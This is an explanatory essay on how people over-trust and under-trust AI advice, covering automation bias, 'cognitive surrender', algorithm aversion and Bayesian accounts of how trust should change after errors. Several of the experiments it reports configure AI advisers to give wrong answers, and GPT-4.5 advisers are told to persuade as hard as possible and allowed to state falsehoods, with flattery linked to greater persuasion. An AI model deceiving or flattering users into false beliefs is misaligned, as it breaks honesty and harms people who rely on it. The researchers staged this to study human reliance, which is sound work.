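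Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so that exactly one of them is right each time. On 60 questions of a familiar type, the AI is right 90% of the time. On the other 40, it is right 30% of the time. Always following the AI would give 66 right answers. The ideal decision-maker follows it on the first 60 and ignores it on the rest, which gives 54 + 28 = 82 right answers and 18 unavoidable errors.

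Now suppose the user follows the AI 70 times, on 55 of the first group and 15 of the second. She can expect 72 right answers, 10 fewer than the ideal. If she had followed it on the best 70 questions instead, she could expect 78. So 4 of the 10 lost answers come from following the AI too often, and 6 come from following it on the wrong questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case, here 82 − 66 = 16, which gives 0.25 and 0.375. Reliance loss corresponds roughly to a badly placed criterion, and discrimination loss to poor sensitivity.

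They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the original researchers had suspected, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so making people more suspicious in general would have hardly helped.

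The result depends on how well the ideal decision-maker could have done, which is hard to estimate when every question is different. Guo, Wu and colleagues used an upper estimate, which can exaggerate discrimination loss, though they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The method also requires people to have their own answer before they see the AI's, and to choose only between the two. The woman on warfarin has no answer of her own, and her best choice may be to phone the pharmacist.

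## Credulity: evidence that people accept too much

If the woman on warfarin believes "they're safe together" and doesn't phone the pharmacist, she has made a mistake, but that alone doesn't show that she trusts AI too much. Definitions of overreliance often fail to separate making such a mistake from trusting too much. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the usual definition as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or delegating a decision to it when that is inappropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) includes only accepting wrong output. Fok and Weld reject this standard, which judges reliance by its outcome. It counts sensible delegation as overreliance whenever a reliable assistant happens to be wrong.

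If overreliance means accepting more than the evidence or the system's accuracy warrants, experiments that measure it have to rule out sensible delegation. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that following AI advice is usually rational, so when people defer to a good assistant, it is hard to tell a failure of judgement from an efficient division of labour. An experimenter can avoid this problem by making the AI wrong almost every time, so that its accuracy gives participants no reason to follow it. But they may still have a reason if the assistants they use at home are usually right, so the experimenter also has to let them find out how often this AI is wrong.

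### From cockpit alarms to chatbots

Psychologists were studying the problem long before chatbots. In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in aircraft cockpits, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. This bias leads to errors of omission, as when a pilot misses a fault because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, as when she acts on a false alarm even though her instruments contradict it. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which people made fewer errors of commission when experimenters held them accountable for accuracy.

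Doctors, too, may accept an AI's diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) also cites research on AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors who had got used to the AI became worse at diagnosis without it. This is a loss of skill rather than automation bias.

A pilot can check a cockpit alarm, which covers one known fault, against other instruments, but a chatbot answers questions about anything, and its user often has nothing comparable to check the answers against.

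### Film questions that the AI gets wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who all answered the same six questions about small visual details in films. One question was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another was about the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and they used an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered the questions incorrectly almost every time. Participants typed their own answers and could always decline. The researchers counted a blank or "I don't know" as declining, but counted tentative replies such as "green?" as answers.

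In the first experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it did so for 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using answers the model had given earlier. This time the rate of "I don't know" answers was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

Study 2 had 812 participants and added a confidence rating after each question. Half the participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

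| | No AI, no pay | AI, no pay | No AI, pay | AI, pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

Unpaid participants with AI attempted almost every question but gave far fewer right answers than those without it. So the AI led people not only to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, but also to get some questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own.

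Most people seem to have copied the AI's answers. Unpaid participants consulted it on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. One of its 18 stored answers, that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Another got the team's white shirts right but not the trim. Someone who copied everything would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on whether the second answer counted, and the unpaid AI group scored 10%.

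Pay made people a little more independent. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 and got more right, but they hardly ever said "I don't know". Under the payment rule, their results work out to an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for paid participants without AI and nothing for someone who declined every question.

Participants may have forgotten about the money, which the researchers mentioned only at the start. In Study 3, the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question. Pay then raised the share of declined questions from 2% to 8% among people with AI, and from 32% to 41% among people without it. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as search summaries now do, and the results were similar. People with AI declined 1% of questions when unpaid and 7% when paid, while people without it declined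 35% and 39%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of pay on declining, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

The AI's error rate in these experiments was artificial. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the question about Monica's car but often answered the other questions correctly. Had participants been shown these models' answers, those who gave up "I don't know" would often have gained a right answer. Nobody has tested whether people give it up as readily when the AI is usually correct. The experiments also used only film trivia and small payments, and the researchers didn't record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked for a better one elsewhere.

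### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave used puzzles that people can check for themselves, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It gave a short explanation with each answer.

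In the first of three studies, 359 people solved seven puzzles each. Those without AI got 45.8% right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when the AI was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants with AI consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Average confidence was 77% with AI and 65.3% without, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

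Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, since they define surrender as a general disposition to let the AI do the reasoning, while automation bias concerns particular errors in response to an aid.

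However, the experiments measured participants' answers, not how much they thought. Across the three studies, participants who consulted an AI that was wrong followed it in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender, and overruled it with a right answer in 19.7%, which they counted as offloading. But the AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, so someone who worked on the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the AI agreed would count as having surrendered. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares people with AI to people without it.

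By the same figures, access to the AI improved overall performance on these puzzles as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right half the time, people with access would average about 51%, compared with 45.8% alone. Participants could still have done much better by following it only when it was right.

People overruled wrong advice more often when they had a reason to. In the third study, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overruled wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92% against 88%, so they weren't just rejecting more advice overall. Their d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, compared with about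 0.3 in the other group. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

### Advisers with a track record

Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, so their study can't show whether the pay or the feedback helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered no money for accuracy and varied the feedback. Participants in their four experiments answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

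The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for each half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to say false things. Participants received a warning that the adviser might be wrong and instructions to think critically.

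In Experiment 1, 123 students were told the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, about a question they had been very unsure of, the helpful adviser persuaded 95% of them, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. After four right answers, helpful advisers easily misled people, succeeding 96% of the time when they argued for a false answer. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure without feedback, and the adviser's record then made practically no difference. The helpful, mixed and unhelpful advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89%.

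People who are unsure of an answer have little to lose by changing it. So in Experiment 3, which had 420 students, Jones and colleagues ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. They also randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. The adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who changed to the wrong answer after a conversation.

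| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback after each answer | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that a bad record makes an adviser more persuasive. The difference between 67% and 21% is large. Feedback made students trust a good adviser more and a bad one less, as calibration requires, but it also made them more likely to be misled when the good adviser eventually gave wrong advice.

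Gullibility alone can't explain these results. Students who met the unhelpful adviser in Experiment 3 heard the same kind of argument from the same model, but those who had learned that its earlier answers were wrong gave up a right answer less than half as often as those who hadn't. Students without this feedback had no clear evidence that the adviser was bad. Students also didn't believe everything they saw on the screen. Of those who saw only a message stating which answer was correct, 17% changed their answer, compared with 42% of those who talked to the adviser.

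Students had some hints that the adviser was unreliable, since they resisted many of its false claims. In the early conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But this didn't make students warier later. Jones and colleagues suggest that someone can be sure enough to keep her own answer without being sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Outside the laboratory, a user who asks about history or a career decision may never find out whether the answer was right.

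Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. Participants ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human adviser's in 65%. A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. In the final conversation, a helpful AI persuaded 90% of people and a mixed one 55%. Helpful human advisers persuaded 51% and mixed ones 45%, which is too close to distinguish.

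The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers told them which answer to defend. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest isn't a mile tall, compared with about 5% for the AI. Trusting the AI more than these advisers was therefore partly good judgement, and the result doesn't show that people would trust an AI over human experts.

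Across the four experiments, the AI deliberately argued for the wrong answer in about half of its conversations, which ordinary assistants don't do. The questions were ones people usually do badly on, the first three experiments used students at one American university, and each participant had only five short conversations.

### Why people accept wrong answers

People may read fluency as competence. Conversation's advantage over a bare message fits this explanation, as does the AI's advantage over human advisers, whose messages were about a quarter as long. But conversations also supply reasons, and GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. A test of fluency would need to give people the same reasons in clumsy prose, and none of these experiments did. In the film experiments, one or two plain sentences were enough to persuade people, probably because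 few had an answer of their own to defend. Flattery may also influence people. Jones and colleagues found that flattering advisers persuaded more people, even when the analysis included only the adviser's opening message, but the researchers hadn't assigned flattery at random.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. This explains why "I don't know" disappeared, but it sits awkwardly with the confidence ratings. If people had only become willing to answer when less sure, they would have given more answers they doubted, and average confidence would have fallen. It rose from 30 to 76. The AI seems mainly to have made people feel that they knew, and someone who feels that has no reason to decline. (Participants rated their confidence after answering, so some of them may have talked themselves into it.)

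Accepting an answer also saves effort. If that is why people do it, paying them for accuracy should reduce how often they accept wrong answers. It did, though most people in the film experiments still accepted them. In Shaw and Nave's studies, people who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to follow a wrong AI. Jones and colleagues also found such people harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves experts in the subject were no harder to persuade than others. Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, however. People given 30 seconds per puzzle in Shaw and Nave's studies consulted the AI no more often than people with unlimited time. The students in Jones's experiments exchanged about six messages with the adviser before giving in, which took more effort than ignoring it.

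### When errors are rare

Attention may also fade because errors are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey on complacency, the tendency to scrutinise an automated aid less as trust in it grows. Someone who has checked fifty answers and found no errors will probably check the next one less carefully.

Some of this is sensible. With the losses from the ibuprofen example (50 for accepting a falsehood, 3 for a conclusive check), checking is worthwhile until the assistant is right more than 94% of the time. At 90%, a user who checks 100 claims loses 300 and catches all 10 errors. If the assistant improves to 97%, she does better to stop checking. She then loses only 150, even though she accepts 3 errors where before she accepted none.

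A user who misses rare errors isn't necessarily complacent. She is complacent if she stops checking while it is still worthwhile, for instance because she treats a question about a prescription drug like the fifty recipe questions before it. She may also keep checking but less carefully, and so spend time on checks that no longer catch much.

None of the three sets of experiments tests this properly, because the AI's errors were never rare. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong half the time, and people still followed most of its wrong answers. Jones and colleagues looked for trust that grows with a good record and found little. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, AI advisers (helpful and mixed combined) persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them. In the last, helpful advisers persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. A fairer comparison, between conversations in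 which the AI was equally likely to be right, showed a rise from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues interpret their results to mean that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. But participants may already have had months of mostly good answers from AI, and five conversations can't show how those months had affected their attention.

### The case that deference is rational

Those months of good answers are also the best defence of the participants. Most people who use AI have found it accurate, and nobody told the film participants that this one wasn't. When participants were paid, answering was worthwhile if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. It was therefore sensible for a participant to answer if they expected the AI to be right nine times in ten, as it might be on ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues are right that the AI wasn't accurate enough to justify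 deferring to it, but participants may have been justified in doing so given the evidence they had.

The defence is stronger still for Jones's students, who got only 49% of the original questions right when they had two options to choose from. Suppose a user is right with probability q and an assistant with probability a, and that they make their errors independently. When they disagree on a two-option question,

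$$P(\text{assistant is right}) = \frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q) + q(1-a)}$$

Suppose a student and an assistant disagree. If q, her chance of being right, is 0.5 and a, the assistant's, is 0.9, the assistant is right 90% of the time, and she should take its answer. If q is 0.95, the figure falls to 32%, and she should keep her own. Some students in Experiment 3 gave up answers they were 95% sure of, which would be a mistake if they were right that often. But across Jones's experiments, people were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. With q at 0.55, the assistant would be right 88% of the time, so a student who knew how often she was wrong when confident would have taken an ordinary assistant's answer.

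Even the 61% of students who followed an adviser after four confirmed errors have a partial excuse. If a student expects 80% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of ten observed answers, four errors lower her estimate only to 57%, which is still better than guessing. But an assistant with 80% accuracy would get four answers in a row wrong only about once in 625 times, if its errors were independent, so she should suspect that this adviser is unlike the others she has used.

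People don't always defer too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice. When they started with the right answer, they switched to wrong advice 1.7% of the time, but that rose above 10% when AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Unlike most of the film participants, these teams had their own answers to compare with the AI's.

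One problem for the defence is how broadly people generalise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a "fallacy of composition", in which people infer from an AI's strong performance on a narrow task that it is competent at untested tasks. Months of good recipes and emails from an AI are weak evidence that it will be right about the pirate ship in *Asterix*. The inference is natural because one ability often indicates another in people, but it is less safe with a system whose accuracy varies widely between tasks. A confidence of 76 out of 100 in answers about obscure film details therefore looks too high, even for someone whose assistant is usually right. Another problem is that paid participants relied on the AI less and did better, although pay doesn't change whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. At least some of the unpaid participants' deference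 was therefore a way to avoid effort, which is reasonable for film trivia when nothing depends on the answer.

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is statistically superior. If the assistant has a history of good answers, the woman on warfarin can reasonably think it is probably right about ibuprofen, but that history doesn't justify relying on its answer without reading the leaflet when a mistake could cause a serious bleed.

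## Distrust: what happens after people see the AI fail

Suppose the assistant tells the woman on warfarin the wrong closing time for her pharmacy, and she drives there and finds it shut. She may then trust it less about everything, including drugs. If she later dismisses a correct warning about ibuprofen for that reason, her distrust has become underreliance. Research on this reaction began well before chatbots, with studies of people who had watched statistical formulas make bad predictions.

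### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied why people often prefer human forecasters to formulas that do better. They cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas predicted health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than people. They suspected that people forgive human mistakes more easily. A driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off, but if her GPS made the same mistake, she might stop using it.

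In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well MBA students had done, using eight facts about each applicant. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, some saw how 15 of their own turned out, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

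People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had also seen the humans' results. The model beat the humans in every study, and 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model make smaller errors on average. Seeing the model's results had the same effect when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, although the humans' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one.

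People who had expected a nearly perfect model were right to lose some confidence in it. In the first study, its predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average and would have earned $1.78 of a possible $10. The mistake was to go back to a human forecaster who was worse, with an average error of about 27 points and earnings of $1.38. Participants in this study, unlike those in the airline study, may have found that difference hard to notice, because at those rates 15 predictions would include about three that were close enough for a bonus from the model and two from the human.

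### Algorithm appreciation, and how the findings fit together

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, told them that another estimate was 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and let them guess again. People moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. Participants also relied more on an algorithm than on other people when they predicted which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers predicted algorithm aversion.

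The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also chose the model more often than the human if they hadn't seen either perform. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors. Jones and colleagues similarly found that reliance on AI starts high and falls only when people get feedback on its accuracy.

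Some of what looks like distrust of machines is confidence in one's own judgment. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security professionals who make forecasts regularly, and ignoring the algorithm's advice made their estimates less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly observed that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

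Later reviews examine whether people prefer AI or humans in general, rather than after errors. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. If either condition failed, they preferred a human. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion varies by context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

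Researchers also use "algorithm aversion" to mean different things. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies the term to any rejection of correct advice from an algorithm, and reports a rate of about 45% both among the general public and at West Point, the US military academy. This definition includes rejections by people who have never seen the algorithm err.

People tend to judge an algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a human. In two studies with 1,199 people, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025, *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*) examined whether this depends on which of the two is the conventional choice for the job. If it does, the double standard should weaken as asking an AI becomes ordinary.

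### Five confident errors

An assistant gives many answers to the same user, so it matters how long distrust lasts. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this over 60 questions in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. They simulated the AI, using fixed rules to produce its answers and confidence scores. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up.

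For each question, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. They then learned the truth. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones.

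After the confident errors, people bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw only normal answers. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%, and earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2. A third group saw five correct answers to which the AI gave only 10–40% confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned 4.2 cents per question, almost as little as the group that saw confident errors.

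The researchers also varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. In this comparison, they measured earnings from question 19 onwards.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
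| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Bets fell as the number of errors rose to five and levelled off beyond that, though earnings kept falling. Bets recovered very little. People who had seen five errors bet no more after question 40 than before it, although the AI had been back to normal since question 16.

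Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of a bet as a measure of trust, but people were betting on their own judgement of whether the AI was right. Someone who was sure the AI was wrong could say so and bet 10 cents. Small bets therefore show that people felt less able to tell when the AI was right, which is a little different from thinking it unreliable. The simulated AI also never apologised or corrected itself, although chatbots often do.

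### A flat response

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to how people use generative AI now. Its 577 US participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from someone else's written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the diagram they needed. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth to the bidder. If the tool succeeds 90% of the time, that is $0.45 (90% of $0.50) for someone who is neutral about risk.

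| Error rate in the demonstration | Average bid | Risk-neutral value at that error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw the tool make more errors bid only slightly less for it. Between the lowest and highest error rates, the tool's value fell by 20 cents but the average bid fell by only 6, so people undervalued the tool most when its error rate was lowest.

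The benchmark is generous because success also depended on the instructions participants wrote themselves. If they expected their own instructions to work only 60% as often as the ones in the demonstration, the tool would be worth $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15 to them. That would explain the first bid exactly, but the last bid was higher than $0.15. Participants' doubts about their own instructions can therefore explain why the bids were low, but not easily why they were so similar.

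Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones, since a person who can't draw three boxes in a row probably can't draw a complicated chart either. But average bids did not differ significantly between easy failures ($0.23) and hard ones ($0.25). An exploratory analysis did find a penalty for easy failures among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI and had seen five such failures. Perhaps people who follow AI already know that it can fail at easy things and succeed at hard ones.

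### What users report

Neither experiment involved an assistant that people had chosen and used for months. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed ChatGPT users from December 2024 to January 2025 about how hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers, had affected their trust. Of the 187 users who answered these questions, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

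Few respondents seem to have abandoned the assistant, and many described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One came close to calibrated vigilance, reporting complete trust in ChatGPT "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% trust when the answer had to be correct. Others had broader doubts. One wrote that the survey's own example of a hallucination "makes me feel insecure" about every answer AI had ever given.

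These percentages are hard to interpret as responses to seeing the AI fail. Only 68% of the users said they had encountered a hallucination, so some of those whose trust didn't change may never have noticed one. Some of those who lost trust did so during the survey. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and people who had given up on AI after a bad experience had little reason to take part.

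How much trust people lose when an AI is wrong may depend on whether they had relied on its answer. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date, and could revise each prediction after seeing an AI's. Learning the true outcomes made people follow the AI more on average. But in an exploratory analysis, participants who had followed the AI and then found that their own first prediction was better trusted it less on the next couple, and often moved their prediction away from its advice.

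People who run into apparent AI errors may differ from those who don't, which can make it look as if the errors caused distrust. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who had just seen an AI contradict something they were very sure of revised their next estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. After adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs, the gap shrank to under one percentage point and was no longer significant. People who are very sure of themselves see more of what look like obvious mistakes, and they also revise less.

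### How far an error should move a user

To judge whether people overreact, we need to know how large a reaction is justified. The simplest estimate of an assistant's reliability is the share of its answers that have proved right, which is Trattner's formula with no weight on what the user heard beforehand. If 18 of 20 answers were right, the estimate is 0.90. One more error would lower it to 0.86 (18/21), and five more would lower it to 0.72 (18/25).

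The effect depends on the length of the record. After 180 right answers in 200, one more error lowers the estimate by less than half a percentage point. After only two answers, both right, it lowers it from 1.00 to 0.67. In general, if r is the estimate after n answers,

$$\text{one error lowers it by } \frac{r}{n+1} \qquad \text{one right answer raises it by } \frac{1-r}{n+1}$$

When r is 0.90, an error moves the estimate nine times as far as a right answer does, so people can lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success without being unfair to AI. Slow recovery is reasonable too, because returning the estimate to 0.90 takes nine right answers in a row after one error and 45 after five errors.

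A lower estimate often shouldn't change what the user does. The woman should check "they're safe together" with the pharmacist whether her estimate is 0.90 or 0.72, since both lie within the 0.30–0.94 band worked out earlier. If the assistant starts with 18 right answers in 20, it would have to make more than 40 errors in a row before she should reject its answers without checking them.

Some evidence suggests that people revise their estimates of an AI's accuracy too little rather than too much. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Participants' beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, prescribes. The flat bids in Anthis's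 experiment look similar.

This seems to contradict Dietvorst's finding because the two experiments measured different things. Biswas asked participants what they believed, and beliefs can shift by a few points. Dietvorst asked them to make an all-or-nothing choice, which a small shift in belief can reverse. After Dietvorst's participants saw the model perform, their confidence in it fell only to about the level of their confidence in the human, yet most then chose the human.

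### When a larger drop is reasonable

A user who judges an assistant by counting its right answers is assuming that its accuracy stays the same. An error may be a sign that accuracy has dropped, for instance because the developer has replaced the model or the user has moved on to a subject it handles badly. Suppose an assistant used to be right 90% of the time, and the user thinks there is a 5% chance that it is now right only 50% of the time. An error is five times as likely at the lower accuracy, so each error multiplies the odds that accuracy has dropped by five.

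| | Before | After one error | After five errors in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting right answers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Allowing for a change | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

After five errors in a row, she should be more than 99% sure that the assistant has changed, because the old version would make five in a row only once in 100,000 tries. Five errors scattered among many right answers would be much weaker evidence. But a user who reasons this way should also regain trust sooner. Nine right answers in a row should bring her back to about even odds that the assistant changed, and twenty should almost rule it out. Someone who sharply lowers her trust after five errors and keeps it low through a long run of right answers isn't following either calculation.

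Errors can also show that the AI's confidence scores are uninformative. Before the confident errors in Dhuliawala's experiment, the AI was right every time its confidence was above 55%. A participant would have seen about five such answers among the first ten questions, then five wrong answers with even higher confidence. By question 15, high-confidence answers had been right only about half the time, so high confidence was almost useless for judging whether an answer was right, and it made sense to bet less.

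By the end of the experiment, she would have seen about 29 right answers given with high confidence and the same five wrong ones, a success rate of 85%. Bets should have recovered much of their earlier drop by then, but they hadn't. One defence of the low bets is that an AI that has had one bad spell without warning may have another. The experiment can't show whether participants reasoned this way or simply stayed wary.

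People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers and its confidence in each, asked whether each answer was right, and then told them the truth. With an overconfident AI, participants judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. They learned to discount its scores rather than ignore them. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants largely failed to learn this. Participants also got fifty rounds of immediate feedback, far more than most users get.

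A larger drop in trust makes less sense when it spreads to unrelated questions. In another of Dhuliawala's experiments, the AI made confident errors only in maths or only in trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for the affected subject and by 0.53 cents for the other, so more than half of the drop carried over. Biswas and colleagues found a smaller carry-over. When people's estimate of accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, it led them to start the next task with an estimate 3–4 points higher. They also cite a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

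Some carry-over of distrust is sensible when the same model answers both kinds of question and the user knows little else about it. But AI accuracy varies so much by task that a wrong closing time should barely change how much the woman trusts the AI's answers about drug interactions. The pharmacy may simply have changed its hours. An error about another common medicine would be much better evidence that those answers are unreliable.

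### Distrust that outlives the model

A user may also keep distrusting an assistant because of an older model's errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that developers often release new models within months, so people who learn from experience may not keep up. First impressions can make this worse. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people whose first experiences exposed a system's weaknesses went on to underestimate it.

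Counting every answer equally is a mistake once the model has changed. Suppose someone saw an old model get 10 of 20 answers right and has since seen its replacement get 9 of 10. If she counts all 30 equally, she estimates the new model's accuracy at 0.63. If she gives each old answer a tenth of the weight of a new one, her estimate is 0.83. The right weight depends on how different the new model is, which she usually can't know, but after a major update old answers should count for much less.

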